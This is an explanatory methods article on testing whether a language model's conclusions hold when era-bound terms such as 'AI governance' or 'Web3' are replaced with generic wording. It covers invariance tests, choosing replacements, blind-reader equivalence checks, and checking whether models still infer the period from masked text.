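# Replacing era-bound terms with generic words to test whether a language model's conclusions hold

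## What the test does and what it assumes

Era-label stripping tests whether a language model's answer depends on terms tied to a particular era, such as "AI governance" or "Web3". A tester asks the model the same question twice, once with those terms and once with generic words in their place, and compares the answers. No published study appears to use the name, and the closest experiments change something else, such as company names, job titles or dates.

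Here is a short item in its original version:

> Rank these five causes by how much good an extra 10 million dollars would do: malaria prevention, pandemic preparedness, AI governance, primary schooling in poor countries, farm animal welfare.

And here is the stripped version:

> Rank these five causes by how much good an extra 10 million dollars would do: malaria prevention, pandemic preparedness, rules for a powerful new technology, primary schooling in poor countries, farm animal welfare.

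The conclusion is the part of the output under test, such as a verdict, a ranking or an estimate, as distinct from its phrasing. If the model ranks AI governance second in its first answer but ranks "rules for a powerful new technology" fourth in the other, the conclusion has changed. If the cause comes second both times and only the reasons differ, the conclusion has held. The tester has to decide beforehand which part of a ranking counts, because two other causes, such as schooling and farm animals, could trade places without changing the position of AI governance.

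An era label is a word or phrase whose use, or whose present sense, marks a text as belonging to a particular period. The era label in this item is "AI governance", and "information superhighway" is an example from the 1990s. The neutral replacement is the generic wording that takes the label's place. A careful tester adds a third version, the control rewording, which changes ordinary words to a similar extent and leaves the era label alone. Here "malaria prevention" could become "protecting people from infection with malaria", which turns two words into six, as the neutral replacement does.

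### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system uses a random number to pick one, adds it to the text and calculates again. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77. The model answers a question in the same way, by producing a probable continuation of it, so changing any word of the question changes the input to every later step.

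Because of the random draw, the same question can also produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature zero the output should in theory repeat exactly, but current implementations often don't guarantee that, as Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) point out in *Fake Date Tests*, a study of economic forecasts by language models. They write an answer as

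$$y = \mathcal{M}_T(x, \varepsilon)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\varepsilon$ is everything random and $T$ marks the information the model trained on. One answer is one draw. Say a model ranks AI governance second in 60% of runs and third in the other 40%. Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree 48% of the time, and a tester who ran each version once could easily take that for a finding.

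The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across billions of tokens of text, and each error leads to a small correction of its internal weights. Later stages train it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and reason through problems. Conversations do not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from a prompt after the conversation ends. A tester can therefore keep the two versions apart by asking them in separate conversations, provided the product has no memory feature that carries text between them.

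A model's training cutoff is the date after which little or none of its training text was written. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term and use the release date instead, because a stated cutoff often fails to match the point where the model's knowledge ends. A period-limited model is trained only on text from before a date its makers chose. Talkie's training text, for example, stops before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) paired Talkie with the present-day GPT-5.5 in a study where people tried to predict each model's moral judgments.

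### What a word carries besides its meaning

A model learns what a word means from the words that appear around it, so it picks up other associations along with the dictionary sense. Jurafsky and Martin warn that if "The professor said that" is usually followed by "he" in the training text, the model may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Words close in meaning can also differ in connotation, the feelings and evaluations associated with them. An earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) contrasts "fake" and "knockoff" with "copy" and "replica". "Web3" presumably also has associations from the sales pitches and post-mortems in which it appeared in the training text.

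These associations change over time, and a model uses the current ones by default. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of words that drifted between neutral and offensive use, reports this problem in trying to detect the drift with models. In the final procedure, a model classified 522 candidate words twice, in separate prompts, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. This left 23 words for experts to check by hand.

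Generic phrases also belong to a period, even when they seem neutral to readers today. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, compares an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the stroke of the ventricle the "real cause" of blood flow, with a current model's sentence that calls the heart's contraction the "primary driver". All the words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. The older phrase also implies a single cause, which the newer one does not.

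### Where the method comes from

Finance researchers came to a similar idea while testing whether a model can predict share prices from the news. They run the model on old headlines, but its training text may already include what happened next. The resulting error is called look-ahead bias. One remedy is to tell the model to disregard everything after a certain date, but *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and Vafa on company earnings calls in which such instructions did not completely remove the bias.

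*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaces the company's name in headlines with "Blahblahblah" to remove both look-ahead bias and a separate problem it calls a distraction effect, where general knowledge about the company interferes with reading the headline's tone. Other researchers insert placeholders such as "FIRM_1", or mask the names and also paraphrase the entire text, according to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025).

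The most thorough version is "entity neutering", which William Mullins of UC San Diego describes in a seminar abstract on the Universidad de Chile's site. One model repeatedly masks and paraphrases an article until a separate model cannot identify the company. Across more than 500,000 financial news articles, models could then name the company no better than chance. Among the articles whose company they could not identify, the sentiment of the raw and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time. This encouraging result suggests that heavy rewriting can leave a conclusion mostly intact. But the method hides company names rather than era labels, and the tone of a news story probably survives rewriting better than a ranking of causes would.

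In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues ask whether models can remove the traces of one unwanted variable from a text while preserving the rest. Era-label stripping is a special case of this task in which the unwanted variable is the period, and the test then compares the model's answers with and without the labels.

The comparison comes from model evaluation, where Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced it in this form in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Their CheckList method includes an invariance test, an idea borrowed from software engineering, in which the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the right answer and expects the same prediction. For instance, changing the place name in a tweet sent to an airline shouldn't change whether the tweet counts as a complaint. Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction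 in 20.8% of such cases, and in 16.2% of cases where the testers exchanged one neutral word for another. The systems tested date from 2019 and are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to newer models. *FLUKE* (2025) applies similar small edits to models as recent as GPT-5, including edits that *should* change the answer.

An invariance test is convenient because it needs no answer key. Nobody knows the correct ranking of five causes, but the tester only has to be confident that the correct ranking is the same for both wordings.

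### The invariance assumption

The whole test depends on the assumption that, for the chosen question, the right conclusion is the same under both wordings. Running the model, however many times, cannot confirm this because it is a claim about the question.

Eliseev and Seleznev give a general form for tests of this family, which they use for prompts that differ in their dates. Adapted to two wordings, it goes like this. Sample $N$ answers to the original version, $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and $N$ to the stripped version, $y'_1, \dots, y'_N$. Summarise each set with a function $s$, such as the average rank of the cause, and compare the summaries with a function $h$, such as the size of their difference. If the assumptions hold, then

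$$h\big(s(y_1, \dots, y_N),\; s(y'_1, \dots, y'_N)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The prediction of no gap rests on three assumptions: the right conclusion is the same in both versions, the replacement kept the relevant facts, and the model responds to those facts and nothing else. If a gap persists, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the gap doesn't show which.

The assumption is reasonable only if any difference in meaning between the two wordings has no bearing on the question. It can't depend on the wordings having identical meanings, because Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft says that probably no two words do. The draft gives the example of "water" and "H2O", which refer to the same substance but belong in different kinds of text. Adding a single adjective can be enough to change the question, as in CheckList's example of "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an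 accredited teacher?"

The funding item is weak by that standard, because "a powerful new technology" might be gene editing or fusion power. Anyone awarding 10 million dollars would want to know which, so a model that ranks the vaguer description lower may be answering sensibly. The assumption is much safer for a question such as whether an argument's conclusion follows from its stated premises, where the name of the technology should hardly matter.

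### Why an answer might change

When the two conclusions differ, there are five candidate causes:

- The label itself may have moved the answer while the relevant information stayed fixed, and that part of the change is the label effect.
- The label may have brought in knowledge of later events, such as what became of the projects that carried the name.
- The neutral replacement may have removed facts that properly bear on the answer, which is information loss.
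- The model may show wording sensitivity, meaning that its answers change when phrasing changes and meaning does not.
- The two answers may differ only through run-to-run variation, as two answers to the same prompt can.

A tester looking for undue influence from a label wants to measure the label's effect, and sometimes the effect of knowing about later events. There is good reason to think label effects exist. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised predicted salaries by about 10%.

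There is equally good reason to think that some of the change in any such test has nothing to do with labels. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the finding that prompts with similar meanings but different wording can significantly change a model's performance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text before benchmark questions and find that even meaningless pseudo-words, made by combining characters at random, can markedly shift the predictions. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the average did not show the changes in individual answers.

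That result is why a test needs two measures. The flip rate is the share of items whose conclusion differs between two versions, in either direction. The net shift is the average change in the conclusion, measured in one stated direction. If stripping the label moves the cause up one place in 15 of 100 rankings and down one place in another 15, the flip rate is 30% and the net shift is zero. A tester who reported only the net shift would call the model steady, and one who reported only the flip rate might wrongly suspect a prejudice for or against the label.

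### Why an answer might stay the same

An unchanged answer is what a stable conclusion would produce, but two duller explanations compete with it.

One problem is re-identification, where the model works out the removed label, or the period, from the remaining text. The funding item is very vulnerable to this. A list that puts "a powerful new technology" beside pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare closely resembles a grant-maker's list from the 2020s, and a model trained on many such lists could infer "AI" unprompted. It would then be answering the same question twice, so matching answers would not be evidence that its conclusion holds. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a project that removes names from text before a model is trained on it, reports the same problem on a larger scale. Its software missed 10 to 13% of the mentions it was meant to hide, and some of the people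 and things whose names were hidden could still be identified from their descriptions.

The other is that the test was too small. Suppose stripping the label flips the conclusion on 5% of items. Ignoring run-to-run variation, the chance of seeing no flips in 20 items is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. It takes 59 items to bring that chance below 5%.

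## Choosing the questions, the labels and the neutral replacements

### Questions that suit the test

A tester should choose the questions before the labels and their replacements, because no replacement works for a question whose correct answer depends on the period. For example, the answer to "What licences does a company need to sell Web3 products?" depends on current law and on how regulators treat that kind of product. If the tester changes "Web3 products" to "online services", a good lawyer would answer differently. A model that also answers differently is correct, but the flip rate counts the change as instability.

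Questions about current law, prices, officeholders or the best product on the market fail for this reason. Questions that ask for a judgment about material in the prompt, such as how strongly a survey supports a claim, usually pass.

Researchers have built several tools that can help with a first selection of questions. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never (as with the chemical symbol for gold). They also marked whether the rate of change depends on circumstances. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games but not between them. A language model assigned the classes, and when six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, its accuracy was 76%, or 81% if a miss by one class counts as correct. Six other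 open models, given no worked examples, agreed with the dataset's class on only 29 to 40% of questions, so a person should check the questions a model selects.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used a simpler filter to remove dated material from the examples that teach their period-limited models to follow instructions. Their prompt tells a small model, gpt-5-nano, to output 1 if a text states facts that could become outdated and 0 otherwise. "As of 2024, React is the most popular framework" gets a 1 because rankings change, while "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" gets a 0 because it will stay true. Many prompts fall between the two, and *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) offers a graded scale for these, from breaking news to general knowledge, with a middle level for texts that mix dated events with lasting principles.

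How long a fact must go unchanged before it counts as settled depends on the field. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) uses a threshold of 20 to 30 years for most facts. The record for the largest known star changed quite recently, for example, while nobody expects the discovery of a new largest lake.

These filters remove the worst questions, but they measure something slightly different from what the test needs. "Who coined the term Web3?" has a permanent answer but is unsuitable because it is about the label itself. A better filter excludes any question whose correct answer would change if the reader learned that the text came from another decade, because the label then supplies relevant information.

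An item can also leave so little room for judgment that a label can't influence the answer. If a company has 3 million dollars and spends 250,000 a month, every competent model will say that the money lasts a year, whatever the company sells.

### Coinages, new senses and names

Newly coined words, such as "doomscrolling" or "stablecoin", are the easiest labels to spot. A search for the word finds every use, and almost all of them have the same meaning.

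Old words with new senses are harder. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained a small model only on text from 1976 to 1995 and tested whether it had learned the word meanings of those years. They chose 20 words whose sense had shifted by the 2020s and had GPT-5 write a pair of sentences for each, with the word hidden for the model to predict. For "token", one sentence was about flowers given as a token of gratitude, and the other was about a governance token for a new decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members typically vote on its decisions through software. The hidden word's log probability was on average 2.78 higher in the old-sense sentences, which makes the word about 16 times as likely there if the logarithms are natural. For another 20 words, whose meanings had changed since the nineteenth century, the log probability was 2.53 higher in the sentences using the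 1976–1995 sense.

The result supports listing each label together with its sense. A tester should replace "token" in sentences about DAOs but not in sentences about gratitude. The "token" pair also shows how hard it is to isolate one word. "DAO" is itself a recent term, so a model trained on text up to 1995 would struggle with that sentence whatever word was hidden. Replacing "token" but not "DAO" would remove very little of the sentence's era-bound language.

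Some labels are part of a real institution's name. Changing "the Web3 Foundation" to "the Online Services Foundation" would replace a real organisation with an imaginary one, and the real one's budget, reputation and history may affect the answer. The safest course is to leave such names alone and drop the item if the name is essential to it. If the institution is incidental, a description such as "a foundation that funds software projects" can replace the whole name.

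### Finding the labels

Dated frequency lists are the most systematic way to find labels. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, developed a method on more than 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths. For each word, they extended its trend from 2021 and 2022 to get the share $q$ of abstracts expected to contain it in 2024, and compared that with the share $p$ that did:

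$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}.$$

The gap $\delta$ picks out common words and the ratio $r$ picks out rare ones. A word expected in 0.1% of abstracts but found in 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.009. A word expected in 50% but found in 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 0.1. Running the same analysis on earlier years, the researchers found "ebola" with a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "zika" with 40.4 in 2017. A tester could also look for large negative gaps to find terms that date a text because people stopped using them, probably including "information superhighway".

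The ratio is unreliable for a newly coined word because the word's expected share is near zero. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore sets a floor for the denominator. The floor is half the word's average share in the base years or the share equal to one abstract in the target year, whichever is larger. If a term appears in none of the base years and then in 20 of 10,000 abstracts, the floor makes its ratio 20 instead of infinite.

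Kobak and colleagues also sorted 829 of these words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". The pandemic's new vocabulary was almost all content words, while the excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, including "delves" with a ratio of 28. The researchers attribute the 2024 words to writing with language models. Era labels are mostly content words, but a prompt full of these style words still looks like a text from the mid-2020s after every topical label has been removed.

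Lists of single words will miss "AI governance", which consists of two ordinary terms. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) ran into this problem while collecting 2,505 recent English coinages for *NEO-BENCH*. They counted words on Reddit, filtered them by search trends and read through the remaining 9,590 candidates, about a tenth of which were real coinages. To find phrases, they searched for news headlines such as "___: What is it?", which produced another 1,100 terms, 713 of them longer than one word. Few terms from any one source appeared among the candidates from the others, so a tester who relies on a single list will miss many terms. Only 217 of the 2,505 coinages were old words with new senses.

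A model can also read each prompt and propose labels. The instruction should ask for every word or phrase that would help a reader guess when the text was written, along with its meaning in that context. The gpt-5-nano prompt that Kelly and colleagues used would work poorly for this because it explicitly excludes the names of tools and products. It gives a 0 to "Use NetBeans profiler for CPU analysis", although the tool's name helps to date the advice.

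Models will probably be worst at the newest labels. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of Korean coinages, found that among models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose by 3.5 points for each year a word had been in use before the model's cutoff. This estimate adjusts for how often the word appeared in a reference corpus, which is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

As a last step, human readers should go through the prompts and mark any wording that sounds like it belongs to a particular period. They will catch new senses of words that barely show up in a frequency count, but they are likely to overlook phrases from their own time, such as the earlier example of "primary driver", which most of them would miss.

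### Five kinds of replacement

A tester can put five kinds of wording in a label's place. The table uses "AI governance" as its example.

| Replacement | Keeps | Loses | Length | Rarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term: "technology policy" | The general area | Whatever is specific to AI | Same | Often more common | Flatter |
| Spelled-out definition: "rules and institutions for controlling software that learns from data" | Most of the meaning | The term's reputation | Much longer | Common words in an unusual combination | Formal |
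| Placeholder: "governance of Technology X" | Grammar and any facts in the prompt | Everything known from the name | Slightly longer | Very rare | Like an exam question |
| Older equivalent: "control of electronic brains" | Part of the subject | Later developments | Longer | Rare in recent text | Quaint |
| Matched term from another field: "biotechnology governance" | Length, grammar and register | The subject itself | Same | Can be close | Close, with associations of its own |

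Rarity should have its own column because a rare word can change an answer regardless of its meaning or reputation. Zheng and colleagues had several systems translate 100 English sentences containing newly coined words into Chinese, and the main commercial ones got 34 to 47% right. When a common word replaced the new one, they got 67 to 73% right. The systems, which included GPT-4, are old now, and "Web3" has been around long enough that current models should know it well. But a label from the past few months could still cause errors, and the tester might mistake a model's unfamiliarity with the word for prejudice against it.

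Zheng and colleagues point out that their substitutes were not exact synonyms. New words tend to appear where no existing word has the same meaning, so a true synonym is often long and awkward. A spelled-out definition is awkward too, but it keeps the meaning. It also needs a longer control rewording, since adding eight words to a prompt may change the answer by itself. Models can draft definitions, but the tester should check them for leftover labels. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 4,759 Chinese neologisms, found that models often described a new expression correctly but, when asked for the form it came from, copied the expression unchanged or gave another with the same meaning.

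Placeholders are less neutral than they look, because models infer meaning from invented names. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models made-up drug names with real pharmaceutical endings. The models tended to treat them as real medicines and invent properties for them, and even "tablecillin" could pass for a drug. Names without such endings drew fewer of these responses. A placeholder like "Chainverse" would presumably suggest blockchains in the same way, so "Technology X" is safer, though a model may still infer what X is without saying so.

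An older equivalent replaces one period with another, and the best evidence for how strongly period vocabulary works on a machine comes from searching an archive. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, studied retrieval from 102,189 articles that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. A retrieval system of this type converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages closest to the query. The researchers wrote three queries about computing, each in the vocabulary of one decade, and looked at the 50 closest passages for each:

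- The 1950s terms, such as "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain) and "Denkmaschine" (thinking machine), drew 48% of their results from the 1950s, which supplied only 24% of the archive.
- The 1960s terms, such as "Lochkarte" (punched card) and "Datenverarbeitung" (data processing), drew 48% from the 1960s, against an archive share of about 36%.
- The 1970s terms, such as "Computer" and "EDV" (electronic data processing), drew 72% from the 1970s, against 41% of the archive, and nothing at all from the 1950s.

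Combining all three vocabularies brought each decade's share of the results much closer to its share of the archive. The earliest years were still underrepresented, with 1950–1954 making up 4.2% of the results but 10.9% of the archive.

Part of this effect may come from the subject, since the 1970s query included "Minicomputer" and minicomputers did not exist in the 1950s. The experiment also measured only which passages were retrieved, and no model drew a conclusion from them. It still shows that an older term can't be treated as neutral, because a 1950s word retrieves 1950s material. If a product searches the web before answering, the two versions of a question may retrieve different documents, and the conclusion may then change because the evidence changed. Turning the search off or supplying the same documents to both versions prevents this.

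A matched term from another field avoids most problems of length and register, but it works only when the subject doesn't affect the answer. Models can also respond differently to two names for the same thing. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, 2024) reports that replacing brand names with generic ones, using pairs matched by physicians, lowered scores on medical questions by 1 to 10%. One suspected cause is that the models had seen the test questions in training and the familiar wording helped them remember the answers.

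### Replacing "AI governance"

The right replacement depends on the question, so it helps to try the candidates on two items. One is the earlier ranking of five causes for an extra 10 million dollars. The other is a survey item:

> A survey contacted 40 AI governance charities and 12 replied. Of those, 9 said their income had grown. On a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly does the survey alone support the claim that most such charities are growing?

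"Technology policy" works in the survey item because the low response rate matters there regardless of the field. But it changes the question in the ranking, because technology policy includes broadband, patents and research subsidies, and much of it aims to speed technology up. Governments already spend heavily on it, so an extra 10 million dollars would make less difference. A model could therefore sensibly move the cause down the list, because it would be judging a larger field.

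"Rules and institutions for controlling software that learns from data" stays much closer to the subject. But it covers spam filters as well as the most capable systems, and it omits the possibility of very powerful AI, which is the main reason some funders care. Adding "and may come to outperform people at most work" would restore that possibility, but it would make the phrase nine words longer and almost certainly give away the original term.

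A model can't complete a ranking that includes "Governance of Technology X" unless the prompt describes X. The tester could add that a few companies build it, that it is improving quickly and that experts disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. The tester then has to add the same description to the original version, or the two prompts will contain different facts.

"Biotechnology governance" suits the survey item very well because it has the same number of words as the original term and sounds like the same kind of charity. But in the ranking it names a different cause, which overlaps with pandemic preparedness, already on the list.

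For the survey item, a tester could reasonably use both "biotechnology governance" and "technology policy" as replacements. If only one of them changes the rating, the cause is more likely to be something about that replacement than the loss of the label. For the ranking, I think no candidate replacement is good enough, and the definition with shared facts is the least bad.

### Replacing "Web3"

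"Web3" is a loose name for online services built on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in common. Users of these services can often own tradable tokens. Here are two items that use the label:

> Should a pension fund put 2% of its assets into Web3 companies?

> A Web3 company plans to double its staff because sign-ups doubled last month. What is the biggest weakness in this reasoning?

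"Online services" works as a replacement in the staffing item because one month of sign-ups is thin evidence in any business. In the pension item, the term is too broad because it also covers email, shopping and video streaming, which include some of the most profitable companies in the world. A model that answered no for Web3 and yes for online services would have answered two different questions, perhaps both correctly.

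Replacing "Web3" with "online services whose users own tradable units on a shared ledger" keeps the feature an investor would ask about, that the units' value can swing sharply. But the new phrase is eleven words long, and "shared ledger" will probably suggest a blockchain to any current model. The replacement also drops the record of companies that called themselves Web3. People disagree about whether that record is evidence or prejudice, so the tester has to settle the question in writing before running anything. A tester who considers it evidence should leave the pension item out.

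"Peer-to-peer networks", a phrase from around 2000, keeps the idea of computers dealing with each other directly, but it drops the tokens and suggests music piracy. "Sector X" gives the pension fund nothing to assess, so the sensible reply is "it depends", and a scorer might record that as a changed conclusion.

For the staffing item, "medical device company" is a reasonable match from another field, though it is longer and sounds more serious. "Cleantech company" would be closer in tone, but "cleantech" is also an era label.

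### Checking equivalence with blind readers

The person who wrote a replacement is a poor judge of it, so other people should check each pair before it is given to any model. The following procedure needs two groups of readers who know the field and did not help write the items.

1. Give each reader in the first group one version of each item, in random order. Ask what they would need to know to answer it. If readers of the original ask about token prices and readers of the stripped version don't, the replacement has changed the question.
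2. Show the second group both versions, again in random order and with no words highlighted. Ask whether the two could have different correct answers and, if so, ask for an example.
3. Mix in decoys. Some pairs should differ only trivially, and others should differ in substance, like the earlier "teacher" and "accredited teacher". Readers who can't tell these apart aren't reading closely enough.
4. Keep a pair only if it meets a standard set beforehand, such as no convincing example from anyone. Send rewritten pairs to new readers.

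The readers should not see any model's answers or learn which result the tester hopes for. Otherwise they may be tempted to find fault with the pairs where the conclusion flipped.

Asking readers for a concrete example where the two versions have different correct answers is a stronger check than asking whether they "mean the same". Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, describes how survey answers can change completely when a question uses "welfare" instead of "poor", without any obvious change in its meaning or intent. A reader could object that the questions do differ, because welfare is a set of programmes and the poor are people. Asking for an example would bring out this objection, which a quick similarity rating would miss. A pair shouldn't fail merely because readers' own opinions differ between the versions, since the label may be influencing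 the readers too.

Using only three readers per pair is common. If one in five knowledgeable people would notice a real difference, all three readers will miss it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). With ten readers, the chance that they all miss it falls to about 11%.

### Freezing the word list

Once the pairs have passed, the tester should stop editing the list. Each entry needs the label, the sense in which it counts as a label, the replacement and any exceptions, such as the names of institutions. The tester should save a dated copy of the list with the prompts, the model version and the scoring rule, and ideally post it publicly. Otherwise, a tester who dislikes the first result can keep trying synonyms until one gives a better result, perhaps without noticing.

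In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, for example, Karasan (2026) searched S&P 500 firms' filings with the US financial regulator for AI-related terms and had a language model classify 26,279 passages by whether they described AI in current use. Before the full run, he fixed the keyword list, the prompt, the model version and the final classification rule. He had also decided to use the model's classifications uncorrected only if at least 85% of the passages it marked as describing current use really did. The figure was 80.6%, so he corrected the estimates using 1,000 passages that a person had annotated. He had also used those annotations to refine the prompt, so he warns that the model's measured accuracy is probably optimistic. A tester can avoid this problem by developing the word list on pilot items and leaving them out of the final test.

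Karasan's main finding was that the operational share, the share of AI passages that describe current use, fell by about half after 2022. To test whether new vocabulary explained the fall, he ran a stable-lexicon check that removed seven terms from the search list: "generative AI", "generative artificial intelligence", "gen AI", "large language model", "LLM", "foundation model" and "transformer model". A passage stayed in the sample if it contained at least one other term from the list.

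| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 25.76% | 13.45% | −12.31 points |
| Newer terms removed | 25.79% | 13.37% | −12.42 points |

The result barely changed, but a large change was unlikely because the shorter list still found 25,271 of the 26,279 passages, a loss of less than 4%. Karasan cautions that the check covers vocabulary that came into use after 2022 and doesn't test whether the list misses earlier wording for similar technologies.

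Karasan dropped terms used to select passages but did not rewrite what the model read, so this differs from era-label stripping despite the resemblance. A passage containing both "machine learning" and "generative AI" stayed in the sample with both phrases intact. To test the labels themselves, he would have had to keep the same passages, replace "generative AI" in the text and have the model classify them again.

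## Checking whether the model can still tell the period

Blind readers can confirm that two versions of an item have the same correct answer, but not whether a model can still identify the period. Prices, institutions, writing style and topic remain in the text after the era-bound terms are replaced, and a model may need only one or two of these clues.

### Clues in a stripped passage

The original version of this invented item began with "A Web3 company":

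> An online services company has 12 remote staff and 18 months of runway. Its users hold tokens that let them vote on fees. Its bank failed in March. Regulators protected every deposit, and the company's cash now earns 4.5%, up from almost nothing at the start of last year. Should it hire ten more engineers?

The interest rate is a price, and it narrows the date a lot. US rates rose from near zero to over 4% during 2022, the fastest rise in about four decades. The unnamed bank resembles Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 and whose deposits US regulators protected in full. The style is a weaker clue. "Runway" is start-up slang for the time until the money runs out, and "remote staff" became a much more common phrase during the pandemic. The topic reveals the label even without the date, because tokens that let users vote on fees are typical of Web3.

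Details that identify a source only in combination are called quasi-identifiers. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* gives an example from an earnings call, in which a company's executives discuss its results with investors. The names of the company and its executives are hidden, but the transcript still mentions a "Financial Analyst Day", "May 6" and "New York". Most human analysts would struggle to name the company, but many language models can identify it as the chip maker AMD.

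Even heavier masking can fail to hide the period. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) print part of an earnings call with placeholders for the names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. The passage still mentioned "design centers", which suggests furniture or interiors, and a "change in the tax laws" that had helped earnings, which fits the US tax cut of December 2017. These were probably among the clues, though the model's answer doesn't show which clues it used.

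### Running the check

The tester should run the check on the same model as the main test, using exactly the same stripped text. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed the second rule when they tested the masking in a stock-trading benchmark. They gave ten models the same masked data that the trading models received and asked them to identify the stock and the date.

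Each question needs a new conversation, separate from the main test, so that a question about the period can't influence the conclusion.

1. Ask when the text was written. Require a single year, even if the model is unsure, and record both exact matches and the average error in years.
2. Offer a choice of periods in random order. They should be close together, such as 2017–2019, 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, because choosing between the 1950s and the 2020s is too easy.
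3. Point to the neutral replacement, explain that it stands in for a more specific term, and ask for that term. Decide beforehand which answers count. For "Web3", the list might include "crypto" and "blockchain".
4. Repeat the first two questions with the original version.
5. Search the answers from the main test, and any reasoning the model displays, for the removed label and the other terms on the list.

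If the tester removed several labels from an item, all of them should stay out while the model guesses one. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar question, a name cloze query, in which a model fills in a missing proper name. Accuracy was consistently higher when one name was missing than when all the names were. Putting the other labels back would therefore make the missing label easier to guess than it is in the real test.

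The comparison in step 4 shows how much the replacement hid the period. If the model picks the right period for 90% of original items and 85% of stripped ones, the replacement hid almost nothing. If accuracy falls from 90% to about the level of guessing, the replacement hid most of the clues that these questions can detect.

The score a model gets by guessing can differ from one divided by the number of options. Most items with current era labels come from the 2020s, so a model that answers "2024" whenever it is unsure will seem to recognise the period. The tester can detect this default by asking the same questions about texts without period clues, such as a plain arithmetic problem.

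The baseline matters a lot when judging a model's guesses. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o single masked headlines about large companies, and it named the right company 7.53% of the time. This is more than five times the 1.41% expected from random guessing, but only slightly better than the 7.01% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines.

Step 5 is the only step that examines what the model did when it wasn't asked about the period. In the trading benchmark, for example, the only market data the models received were prices and figures calculated from them. When one model could see the real stock codes, it recommended buying more of a stock it described as a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have learned from the numbers. With the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

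If a removed label such as "crypto" reappears in an answer, the model has recovered it. The model may also have recovered a label that doesn't appear in the answer, because models don't always mention everything that affects their answers. Some matches may be only one of several guesses, so a person should read the matches before counting them.

### What models recovered from masked text

Entity neutering, the mask-and-paraphrase loop by Engelberg and colleagues, includes a check like this. The loop brought recognition down to chance in news articles. According to the abstract on the Universidad de Chile's site, the researchers also demonstrated it on earnings calls and on the sections of company reports where managers discuss results.

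Lopez-Lira and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with earnings calls. They took chief executives' opening statements from calls between January 2006 and September 2023, masked them with the entity-neutering approach, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year. The model's training data ended in October 2023, after all of these calls.

| Calls from | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
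|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Amazon | 85% | 31% | 4% |
| Large companies | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium companies | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small companies | 31% | 33% | 6% |

For era labels, accuracy on years matters more than accuracy on companies. Random guessing among the 18 years would be right about 6% of the time, but GPT-4o got the year right in a third of the calls from small companies. Its accuracy on companies fell by more than half between large and small firms, while its accuracy on years fell by only a quarter. Presumably, executives of small companies also talk about recessions, tax changes and shortages, which can date a call even if the model cannot identify the company.

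The two sets of results may differ because the neutering loop stops once the checking model fails to name the company, and a stronger model or a different prompt might still identify it. The loop also doesn't test whether the model can identify the date. A tester who adapts the loop for era labels should use the model under test as the checker and ask it for both the period and the missing term.

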